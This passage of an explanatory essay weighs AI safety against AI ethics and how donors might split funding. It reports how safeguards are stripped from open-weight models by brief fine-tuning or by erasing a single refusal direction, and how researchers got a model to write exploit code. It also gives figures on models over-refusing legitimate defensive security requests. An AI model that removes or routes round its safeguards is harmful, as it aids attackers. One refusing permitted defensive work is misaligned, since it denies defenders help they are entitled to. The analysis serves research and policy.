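- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- poor information about training data
- changes between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often ask different questions about the same problem. When the pool of job applicants changes, for example, an ethics researcher asks whether a hiring program is still fair, and a safety researcher asks whether it still works. An earlier version of the study, from March 2026, reported that the two fields' language had become more similar over time.

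### Misunderstanding or real disagreement?

Häggström argues that the perceived conflict comes mostly from misunderstandings. Both groups want AI to benefit people, and he thinks they should unite against "accelerationists", who see regulation as a greater threat than AI itself. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who made a similar point just after ChatGPT's release, when users had quickly got around its restrictions and made it produce racist insults and drug recipes. Alexander's point was that a company's inability to prevent this concerns both sides.

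But Häggström's own chapter describes a disagreement that better communication won't remove. He says a core issue is whether the risk of extinction is real. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the large technology companies, has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on preventing extinction is wasted even if ethics loses nothing; otherwise, the work is necessary even if ethics loses a little. People who disagree about this will also disagree about what counts as a distraction.

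The philosopher Huw Price thinks that the critics set the wrong standard of proof. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. Engineers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 launches, so the expected number of deaths per launch was

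7 × 1/100 = 0.07.

A disaster that killed all eight billion people would have the same expected toll at odds of about one in 114 billion. Taken literally, this reasoning would let anyone block any project by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price accepts that objection in principle but replies that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His rule is a good answer to people who want to stop discussing extinction, but not to those who accept the risk and think it already gets enough money. Price agrees that time and money are finite.

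Häggström also observes that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back come from ethics researchers. He says his sympathies lie mostly with safety. One explanation for the difference, less flattering to safety researchers, is that they have had less reason to complain because wealthy donors have cared about their subject. Some of those donors also exclude ethics without calling for it to step back. For example, Coefficient Giving's programme for founders rejects every proposal unrelated to catastrophic risk.

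### Attempts to bring the fields together

Some researchers have argued for years that the two kinds of work help each other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), safety researchers Brauner and Chan wrote that solving AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how safety researchers have since responded to criticism from ethics researchers by including more work on governance and the wider systems in which people use AI.

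The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to unite the fields in one organisation. It holds a conference and publishes the papers, including one by Roytburg and Miller in July 2026. The two researchers welcome the association but note that even its calls for papers tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. People can then attend the same event without having to discuss their disagreements, which is roughly what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mean by coexistence.

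Roytburg and Miller propose joint tracks in which every paper needs at least one technical scientist and one social scientist as authors, and reviewers come from both fields. They also suggest shared tests, which might check both whether a model resists jailbreaks and whether it treats different groups fairly. Developers would then notice if improving one made the other worse.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about merging the communities, because separate groups can pursue different ideas and a forced compromise might weaken both. They would rather start with problems that need both kinds of expertise. The most promising is deciding whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. In the bridging papers, researchers typically use a method from safety, such as training a model on a written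 set of principles, to study a question from ethics, such as who should choose those principles.

None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making systems robust against errors or attacks, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers do. This looks like a missed opportunity, because a failure can also be unfair. If a medical program becomes less accurate when a hospital starts to use it, its accuracy may fall much more for patients who were rare in its training data. An engineer who checks only the average could miss this, as would an ethics researcher who checks only the original data.

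## When does reducing one risk increase another?

Some safeguards would conflict even if money were unlimited. If a company publishes a model so that outsiders can audit it, criminals can download it too. More money can only make such a conflict milder, for example by paying for better filters or for staff who check whether users are really defending systems against attack. By contrast, an agency that has to choose between a bias audit and a cybersecurity team because of cost could fund both with a bigger budget.

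### Should developers publish model weights?

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can look for biases, check the developer's claims and study the model's inner workings. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of languages that the big developers neglect can adapt it, and power over AI spreads beyond a few firms. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, but the framework also describes the dangers in detail.

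The main danger of releasing a model's weights is that users can remove its safeguards. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. Anyone who has the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model again. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the British AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough.

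A developer that releases a model openly also loses the ability to watch for misuse, suspend a user or repair a fault for everyone at once. It can publish a better version but can't recall the old one. Accidents become more likely too, because fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

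*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting the publication of model weights misses the real problem, since researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The experiment is a good reason to control fine-tuning services, but it doesn't show that publishing weights adds no risk, because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the examples customers send and close their accounts.

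How much risk releasing a model openly adds depends on what attackers can already get. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Keeping a model closed therefore mostly delays attackers rather than stopping them, though defenders can use the delay. Tse and colleagues point out that few people can modify the largest open models, because doing so takes expensive hardware and expertise. But one well-equipped group can share its modified copy with everyone else.

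Developers can reduce the danger by removing hazardous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text relevant to biological weapons. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge, whereas the best earlier methods had withstood only several hundred. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Hacking knowledge would also be harder to filter out, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

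Before publishing a model, developers can also fine-tune it for harm and test the result. This seems to be rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found reports of such tests for only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The case for publishing a model is strong when attackers can already do the same things with other tools, but much weaker when the model is well ahead of those tools in hacking or biology, particularly if nobody has tested it this way.

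### Restricting models that can hack

To protect a program, defenders look for flaws and often write code to prove that someone could exploit them. Attackers need the same flaws and similar code, so a filter that checks only the request can't reliably distinguish attackers from defenders.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending live networks in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they were authorised, but only 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers removed that statement. These models are long out of date, and the count of refusals includes vague answers. But the difficulty remains, because an attacker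 can also claim to be a defender.

Anthropic now checks who the user is as well as what they ask. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

The first public version, Fable 5, showed how much such safeguards can hinder defenders. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with filters deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless. Three days later the American government imposed export controls, because Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a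 letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, defenders lost some useful help, while attackers could still easily get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw Amazon's findings, also said the prompts supported defensive work.

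The filters have since become more precise. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. The percentage doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks affect defenders, who then get an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8.

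Access to the strongest model is valuable. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, about 150 more flaws than the company's Opus 5.5, which rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off.

Defenders can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Target waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
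| Red team (authorised attacks to test security) | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialised (power grids and other critical systems) | Organisations only | None; reviews involve the American government |

This helps an open-source maintainer more than a freelance tester, who can't get red-team access on their own. Verified users may still have some requests blocked. The programme also gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out.

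Another way to reduce the conflict is to share a model's findings more widely than the model itself. Business customers outside the programme can have Mythos scan their code through a separate product, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35m fund for securing open-source software. All these measures need to reach defenders quickly, because if open models catch up within several months, a defender who waits weeks for approval loses a good part of the head start the restriction was meant to provide.

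### Toxicity filters and African American English

Filters against hateful text can silence people who have written nothing hateful. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied programs trained on widely used hate-speech datasets. The programs were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Part of the problem came from the people who had labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect.

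In 2021 Albert Xu and colleagues found a related problem in language models that write text. When they tested models on different dialects after applying common methods for making them less toxic, the models did especially badly with African American English. Silva and Oduro also cite a 2025 study in which alignment training harmed speakers of the dialect.

More recent research has found bias at several stages of building a model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from training data. This dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate with it. These figures don't measure how often the filters in today's commercial chatbots make such mistakes.

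An average can easily hide the problem. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts in standard English and 2% in African American English, and 5% of posts are in the latter. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2% = 1.05%,

which looks fine although one group faces twice the risk. Developers should therefore measure false alarms separately for each dialect and give labellers more context.

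Much of this conflict comes from mistakes, so better data can reduce it a lot. But some will remain, because a less sensitive filter lets through more real abuse, including abuse of Black users, and software that adjusts for dialect may have to guess a user's race.

### Tracing AI content without exposing the speaker

A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-generated text, images or sound that software can detect. A provenance record travels with a file and lists the tools that made or edited it. Both can help a journalist recognise a fake. But a watermark that also identifies the user can expose a dissident who used AI to translate a leaflet or disguise her voice.

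Identifying someone takes very little hidden information. Marking a file as made by AI takes one bit, and 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

Colour laser printers are a precedent for this kind of trade-off. Many add tiny yellow dots to each page, and in 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that one such pattern encoded the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The dots are meant to counter forgery, but they also mark pamphlets and leaked documents.

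Anonymous political speech has a long history and some legal protection. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets. Officials had used the law to fine a woman $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets that opposed a school tax.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people AI labels have exposed, so the size of this harm is unknown. The benefit is also uncertain because, as Tse and colleagues observe, users of open-weight models can remove the labels or run the model without them. A foreign propaganda agency will probably do that, but an ordinary activist may not know the label exists.

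The best compromise is to label the content without identifying the person who made it. A mark could show that AI made a recording, while the company keeps any account records separately and releases them only under a court order. Paid political advertising can reasonably have stricter rules, because a campaign that buys airtime has a weaker claim to anonymity than a voter who hands out leaflets.

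### Secrecy and learning from accidents

Armies hide weaknesses in their targeting software so that enemies can't exploit them, and companies hide security flaws until they have a fix. But this secrecy also keeps people who run similar systems from avoiding the same failures. The Pentagon still hadn't published its Minab investigation in late November, so other armed forces had to rely on press reports to judge whether their own systems had the same faults.

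Secrecy can also distort a public decision, as it did in the dispute over Fable 5. Few outsiders had seen Amazon's findings, so for more than two weeks most people couldn't judge whether the danger justified the export controls. Anthropic didn't publish its comparison with weaker models until the day the controls ended.

The accidents that secrecy causes are hard to count because secret accidents don't appear in the statistics. Aviation offers a model for reducing them. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. It has received more than two million reports.

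AI companies could use a similar body. Armed forces would probably need a classified version that they shared with allies and later summarized for the public. Neither would work as well as full publication, since a summary vague enough to be useless to an enemy may also be too vague to help an engineer.

### Privacy and accuracy for small groups

A hospital may want to use patient records without letting anyone work out whose records they were. The standard method, differential privacy, adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. For every possible result,

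P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same must hold the other way round. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

Suppose the hospital publishes the share of patients in each ethnic group who had a side effect, with ε = 0.1. A common version of the method adds a typical error of √2/ε, or about 14 patients, to each count, however large the group is. This throws the published share off by about 0.14 percentage points for a group of 10,000, but by about 14 points for a group of 100, which may make the figure useless.

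Training a model with differential privacy helps protect the people in its data, but it can make the model less accurate for small groups. The method limits how much the model can learn from any one record and then adds noise. Large groups still have enough records to correct the model's mistakes, but small groups may not. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a program to classify faces by gender. When they used differential privacy, the program was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than without it.

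To improve accuracy for small groups, developers can start with a model trained on public data, so that it has less to learn from the private records, or collect more records from those groups. They can also choose a larger ε, which weakens privacy. But members of a small group are often the easiest to identify, so weaker privacy may be most dangerous for the groups where it improves accuracy most.

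### Measures that help several areas

**Incident reporting** can help with all five areas, because one report may contain lessons for several kinds of specialist. If an attacker hijacks a hospital's AI agent, security staff learn about the attack and safety engineers learn how the agent failed. Reports are more useful if people describe severity in the same way. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for jailbreaks with four criteria:

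- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easy it is to find

A detailed report can also teach criminals a new method before anyone has a fix. Developers of open-weight models can't report much, because they can't see how people use the models.

**Independent audits** can check one system for bias, security flaws and dangerous abilities. Silva and Oduro found that only 0.4% of safety papers use evidence from audits, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers. An auditor needs access to the system and the freedom to publish bad news. According to Anthropic, American government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but a company's account of tests on its own product is weaker evidence than a report by the testers. An audit also goes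 out of date when the developer or a user changes the model.

**Protecting model weights** from theft stops thieves from removing the safeguards and keeps hostile armies and propaganda agencies from getting the model. It does nothing about a biased model or a harmful decision by the company that owns it. It also has no purpose once a developer has published the weights, so a government can't require both protection and publication for the same model.

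**Interpretability** can help a safety researcher find a hidden goal and an ethics researcher find out why a program rejected someone. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of safety papers examine the inside of models, compared with 2.2% of ethics papers, so ethics researchers could probably use these methods more.

Interpretability can also help attackers. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that, in each one, a single pattern of internal activity controlled whether the model refused a request. Erasing that pattern switched off most refusals without fine-tuning. The finding showed researchers how fragile these safeguards are, but it also gave anyone with the weights a way to remove them with little computing power.

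### Which measures help which areas?

The marks below are rough judgements. "Unclear" means either that a measure has effects in both directions or that it has little direct effect.

| Measure | Accidents | Ethics | Cybersecurity | Military security | Misinformation and elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Unclear: more testers, but no recall | Helps: outsiders can check for bias | Unclear: helps attackers and defenders | Unclear: allies and enemies both gain | Harms: users can remove labels |
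| Restricting models that can hack | Unclear: little direct effect | Harms: companies choose who gets access | Unclear: slows attackers and some defenders | Unclear: allies may lose access too | Unclear: slows attacks on election offices, but also their defence |
| Toxicity filters | Helps: fewer abusive answers by mistake | Unclear: less abuse, but unfair to some dialects | Unclear: little direct effect | Unclear: little direct effect | Unclear: false claims can be polite |
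| Labelling and tracing | Unclear: little direct effect | Harms: can expose anonymous speakers | Helps: can reveal cloned voices in fraud | Helps: can reveal faked battle footage | Helps: reveals some fakes |
| Secrecy | Harms: others repeat the mistake | Harms: people can't challenge decisions | Unclear: hides flaws from both sides | Unclear: protects systems but hides failures | Harms: outsiders can't check chatbots |
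| Training for privacy | Harms: can reduce accuracy | Unclear: protects people, but small groups lose accuracy | Helps: models leak less data | Unclear: less leakage, but less accuracy | Unclear: little direct effect |
| Incident reporting | Helps: others can fix the same fault | Helps: reveals patterns of unfairness | Helps: spreads warnings, if a fix exists | Unclear: may also inform enemies | Helps: shows which fakes are spreading |
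| Independent audits | Helps: can find faults before release | Helps: can measure unequal errors | Helps: can test defences | Helps: if testers can report failures | Helps: can check answers about voting |
| Protecting weights | Unclear: doesn't fix faults | Unclear: doesn't fix bias | Helps: thieves can't remove safeguards | Helps: keeps models from enemies | Helps: keeps labels in place |
| Interpretability | Helps: can reveal hidden faults | Helps: can explain decisions | Unclear: can expose backdoors, but also ways to remove safeguards | Unclear: operators may lack time to use it | Unclear: little direct effect |

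## How should a limited budget be divided?

A donor's next pound should go where it will do the most good, which may not be where the danger is greatest. If an area is already well funded, its best projects probably have money, and the next pound may do more good on a smaller problem. A simple model makes this precise, but its result depends heavily on how much weight the donor gives to catastrophic risk, which is what people disagree about most.

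### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Coefficient Giving devised the usual method for comparing problems, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a more exact version. 80,000 Hours, which offers careers advice, breaks the value of an extra pound into three parts:

- **Importance:** how much good it does to solve 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability:** how much of the problem gets solved when its resources grow by 1%.
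- **Neglectedness:** by what percentage one more pound increases those resources.

When they are multiplied, the middle terms cancel:

(good ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ £1) = good ÷ £1.

Neglectedness matters because £1m doubles the budget of an area that has £1m, but adds only 1% to the budget of an area that has £100m.

The result depends on how people define the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem, such as "malaria", tends to look better than a broad one, such as "global health". A campaigner could therefore make fraud look more urgent by comparing "cloned-voice calls to pensioners" with "catastrophic risk". The result also depends on whose work people count, since accidents look more neglected if a donor ignores what carmakers spend on reliable software.

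### A simple model

Suppose that spending *x*ᵢ million pounds a year on area *i* does

*w*ᵢ × ln(*x*ᵢ)

units of good, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the budget then adds the same benefit, so going from £10m to £20m helps as much as going from £80m to £160m. The weight *w*ᵢ combines importance and tractability. The next £1m does about *w*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ units of good, and dividing by *x*ᵢ takes care of neglectedness.

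If *w*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ is higher in one area than in another, moving money from the second to the first does more good. The best split therefore makes this ratio equal in every area, so each area's share of the money matches its share of the weights.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Catastrophic risk has a weight of 50 and already gets £80m a year. Ethics has a weight of 30 and gets £10m, and election integrity has a weight of 20 and gets £10m. A new donor has £20m to give.

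1. With the new money, the three areas will have £120m in total.
2. Splitting this 50:30:20 would give catastrophic risk £60m, ethics £36m and elections £24m.
3. Catastrophic risk already has more than £60m. The donor can't take money away from it, so it gets nothing.
4. Ethics and elections have £20m between them, or £40m with the gift. Splitting this 30:20 gives them £24m and £16m.
5. Each already has £10m, so the donor gives £14m to ethics and £6m to elections.

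As a check, the next £1m would now do 30/24 = 1.25 units of good in ethics and 20/16 = 1.25 in elections, but only 50/80 = 0.625 in catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has the largest weight but gets nothing because other donors already give it more than its share.

If the donor thinks the weight for catastrophic risk should be 200, the ideal split of £120m becomes £96m for catastrophic risk, £14.4m for ethics and £9.6m for elections. Elections already have £10m, so this time they get nothing more. Catastrophic risk and ethics share the remaining £110m in the ratio 200:30, or £95.7m and £14.3m. The donor therefore gives about £15.7m to catastrophic risk and £4.3m to ethics.

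| Weight of catastrophic risk | Gift to catastrophic risk | Gift to ethics | Gift to elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £0 | £14m | £6m |
| 100 | £0 | £14m | £6m |
| 150 | £10m | £8m | £2m |
| 200 | £15.7m | £4.3m | £0 |
| 300 | £20m | £0 | £0 |

As the weight rises from 100 to 300, the amount given to catastrophic risk goes from none of the budget to all of it. Informed people can easily disagree by a factor of three about a catastrophe that has never happened, so two careful donors could use the same model and fund entirely different things.

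A donor who thinks weights of 50 and 200 are equally likely to be right should use the average, 125, which makes the gifts about £5.7m, £10.6m and £3.7m. Whichever weight is right, this split does nearly 90% as much good as the best possible one. Using 200 when 50 is right achieves only 55%, and using 50 when 200 is right achieves 77%.

Logarithmic returns are themselves an assumption. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that they fit areas with many different problems, because people solve the cheapest ones first. For example, the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. But Cotton-Barratt also cites a study in which returns in young fields followed a square root, and parts of AI safety are young. If returns follow a square root, each area's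 ideal share is proportional to the square of its weight, so in the first example ethics would get £17.7m and elections £2.3m.

### When the assumptions fail

In the model, every pound does some good, but some real projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose a service that warns election offices about attacks needs another £10m before it can open. The £6m in the first example would then be wasted, and the donor should give £10m or nothing. Spending all £20m on ethics does 30 × ln(3) ≈ 33 units of good, and spending only £10m on it does 30 × ln(2) ≈ 21. The warning service is therefore worth funding only if it does at least 12 units of good.

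*Against neglectedness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that work on some problems, such as developing a vaccine, produces almost all of its benefit at the end. Every hour of work is then equally necessary, so donors shouldn't stay away just because others have already done a lot. The post also recommends that donors check whether returns actually diminish for each problem instead of assuming they do. This is good advice, though hard to follow in AI safety because few areas have a reliable measure of progress.

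Some measures help several areas at once, as incident reporting and independent audits do. The donor should then add up the benefits. Suppose £1m spent on audits does 60% as much for ethics as £1m spent on ethics directly, and 60% as much for elections. After the gifts in the first example, direct spending does 1.25 units of good per £1m in either area, whereas audits do

0.6 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 1.5.

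Audits are the better choice even though they are second best in both areas. If a measure harms an area, as publishing model weights can, the donor should subtract that harm from the measure's benefits.

Risks can also rise together. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that war, climate change and poverty may make an AI catastrophe more likely by weakening cooperation and encouraging haste. An arms race could lead an army to deploy an untested weapon and a company to skip safety tests. A donor who treats these as separate problems may overlook work on their common cause, such as arms control.

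The same applies to the grants themselves. If two projects each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that both fail is 25% if they are independent, but could be 50% if both depend on the same company giving researchers access to its models. In a comment on the forum post *Uncorrelated bets*, someone from the charity Founders Pledge explains that its climate fund looks for projects that succeed in situations where its other projects fail. It does this because climate damage gets disproportionately worse as warming increases, so help is worth most when other efforts have failed. A donor worried about AI disasters could do the same, for example by paying for emergency planning as well as prevention.

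Finally, donors react to each other. Suppose a second donor had planned to give £14m to ethics, but sees the first donor's gift and moves the money to catastrophic risk. Ethics ends up with what it would have had anyway, and the first donor has in effect funded work on catastrophic risk, where the money does the least good. Donors can prevent this by announcing their plans early and asking other donors about theirs.

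Donors can also pool their money. The UK AI Security Institute reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6m to the £27m pool for the institute's Alignment Project. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 60 were selected. A common pool saves researchers from applying to each backer separately, but if its reviewers dislike an idea, the idea loses several potential funders at once.

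### What technical experts would fund

Weights for real research topics have to come from somewhere, and one option is to ask researchers. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. (Joe O'Brien, who led the survey, is not the O'Brien who led the work on filtering biology out of training data.) The experts rated how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

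- **Importance:** solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10bn in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10m over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. The table shows the top six topics:

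| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
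| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

The experts clearly preferred testing, monitoring and forecasting to theory, but the exact order means little. Forecasting would have dropped from first place to third if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5. Monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities are safer choices because more people rated them and the raters mostly agreed. One expert worried that better forecasting could help developers build more dangerous models, which would offset some of its benefit.

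Nine topics scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. Six are about security:

- controlling access to model weights (importance 4.75, tractability 2.75)
- securing the supply chain of hardware and software (4.57 and 3.00)
- stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere (4.00 and 2.75)
- protecting weights and encryption keys (4.50 and 3.25)
- running models in isolated, tamper-proof environments (4.57 and 3.43)
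- detecting altered models or poisoned data (4.00 and 3.00)

The other three concern how language models reason, how to get a model to reveal what it knows, and how to use weaker AI systems to train stronger ones safely. Most of the nine tractability scores are close to 3, the neutral answer, so the experts doubted that $10m would succeed but were not convinced it would fail. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes over two to five years and think governments are best placed to fund them. Work on these topics may need a minimum size.

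The survey can't help a donor choose between safety and ethics. The researchers dropped any topic that fewer than three people had rated on either question, which removed all 20 topics under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, including preventing AI from concentrating power. The absence of these topics from the ranking doesn't mean experts consider them unimportant. The survey also left out governance research from the start, and 84% of the experts who described their background worked in machine learning or computer science.

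Multiplying the scores can also understate large differences between topics. Work on a topic rated 5 might prevent ten times as much harm as work on one rated 4, but the formula treats it as only 25% better. 80,000 Hours avoids this by using a scale on which every two extra points mean a tenfold difference.

In some areas, the main need may also be to get existing methods used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the science for preventing AI-generated child abuse images is comparatively mature, that the main obstacles are getting companies to agree on standards and use them, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In such cases, a donor may do more good by funding inspections or campaigns than by funding another paper. The 2026 edition also gave more prominence to society's ability to cope with failures and misuse,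 which O'Brien's survey of work on and around models largely left out.

### Concentrate on the largest expected harm?

One approach is to multiply each harm by its probability and concentrate on the largest result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI that could transform the economy. In its main scenario, such AI raises economic growth to 30% a year but might immediately cause human extinction. A government acting for everyone's good should allow it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The paper calls the underinvestment in safety "colossal".

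Even if that is right, it doesn't settle how a donor should spend £20m. The paper compares the total danger with the total effort, but the donor needs to know what the next pound will achieve. In the first example, catastrophic risk received no money despite having the largest weight.

A more serious problem is what philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines a popular rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, which is to weight each theory's verdict by its probability and add up the results. A theory that claims enormous stakes can then win however unlikely it is. Suppose a donor is 99% sure of a theory on which a grant to ethics does 100 units of good. The remaining 1% goes to a theory on which a grant to prevent extinction does a million units, because it counts all future generations. The expected values are

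0.99 × 100 = 99 and 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,

so the donor ends up acting on a theory that is almost certainly false. Diminishing returns don't solve this, because a large enough weight still takes the whole budget.

Price replies that the probability of an AI disaster isn't tiny. That answers the charge when the case rests on people alive today and a probability of a few per cent. It doesn't help when the result depends on trillions of future people, because the number of people then largely determines the result and the evidence about AI hardly matters.

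### Spread money across moral outlooks?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposed an alternative called worldview diversification, in which a donor puts significant money behind each worldview they find highly plausible. His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping poor people now, reducing animal suffering or preventing global catastrophes.

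His main argument is that returns diminish. He guesses that in a field like AI risk, spending ten times as much may do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any of the others. Giving the whole budget to the best one does 10 units of good (2 × 5), while dividing it evenly does 14 (5 + 9 × 1).

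Karnofsky also argues from fairness. If people with different values had to agree on rules before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever gets the money will support everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. He estimates that the rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others would gain far more. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), he turned this into a plan for separate "buckets" of money, whose sizes depend partly on how plausible each worldview is and partly on such fairness agreements.

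Karnofsky gives the best argument against his own approach. By his 2016 estimates, $100 could save a year of human life by preventing malaria, while one cent spent on campaigns for caged hens could do the equivalent of adding a year to a hen's life. Per dollar, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, 100 times as much if it matters a hundredth as much, and none if hens don't matter at all. The two causes would do about equal good only by coincidence, so a donor who splits money between them is almost certainly wasting some of it.

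He replies that such calculations are too fragile to justify a factor of 10,000, and that on balance he considers the plausible worldviews roughly comparable in value. This is a judgement, not a proof, and he accepts that diversification makes no sense for someone confident that one cause is far better. He also thinks diversification suits large funders, not someone who gives $100,000 a year.

A funder can also diversify across causes but concentrate within a programme. Coefficient Giving supports malaria prevention and animal welfare, but limits its programme for AI safety founders to catastrophic risk. The fairness argument also applies within AI, because someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could make the same agreement before knowing whose views the richest donors would share.

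### Spread money across research bets?

Even donors who care only about catastrophic risk have to choose between theories of how to prevent it. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) recommends supporting teams that make different assumptions. Some researchers expect future AI to resemble today's systems and run experiments on current models. Others don't, and try to work out safety from first principles. They also disagree about whether to write down rules for an AI or let it learn from human feedback, and whether to build one unified system or many parts that check each other.

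On this approach, a project's value depends on what others are doing. Krakovna defends the controversial theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because it rested on assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also mentions rejecting weak proposals and choosing among the rest by lottery, an unusual way to keep research diverse.

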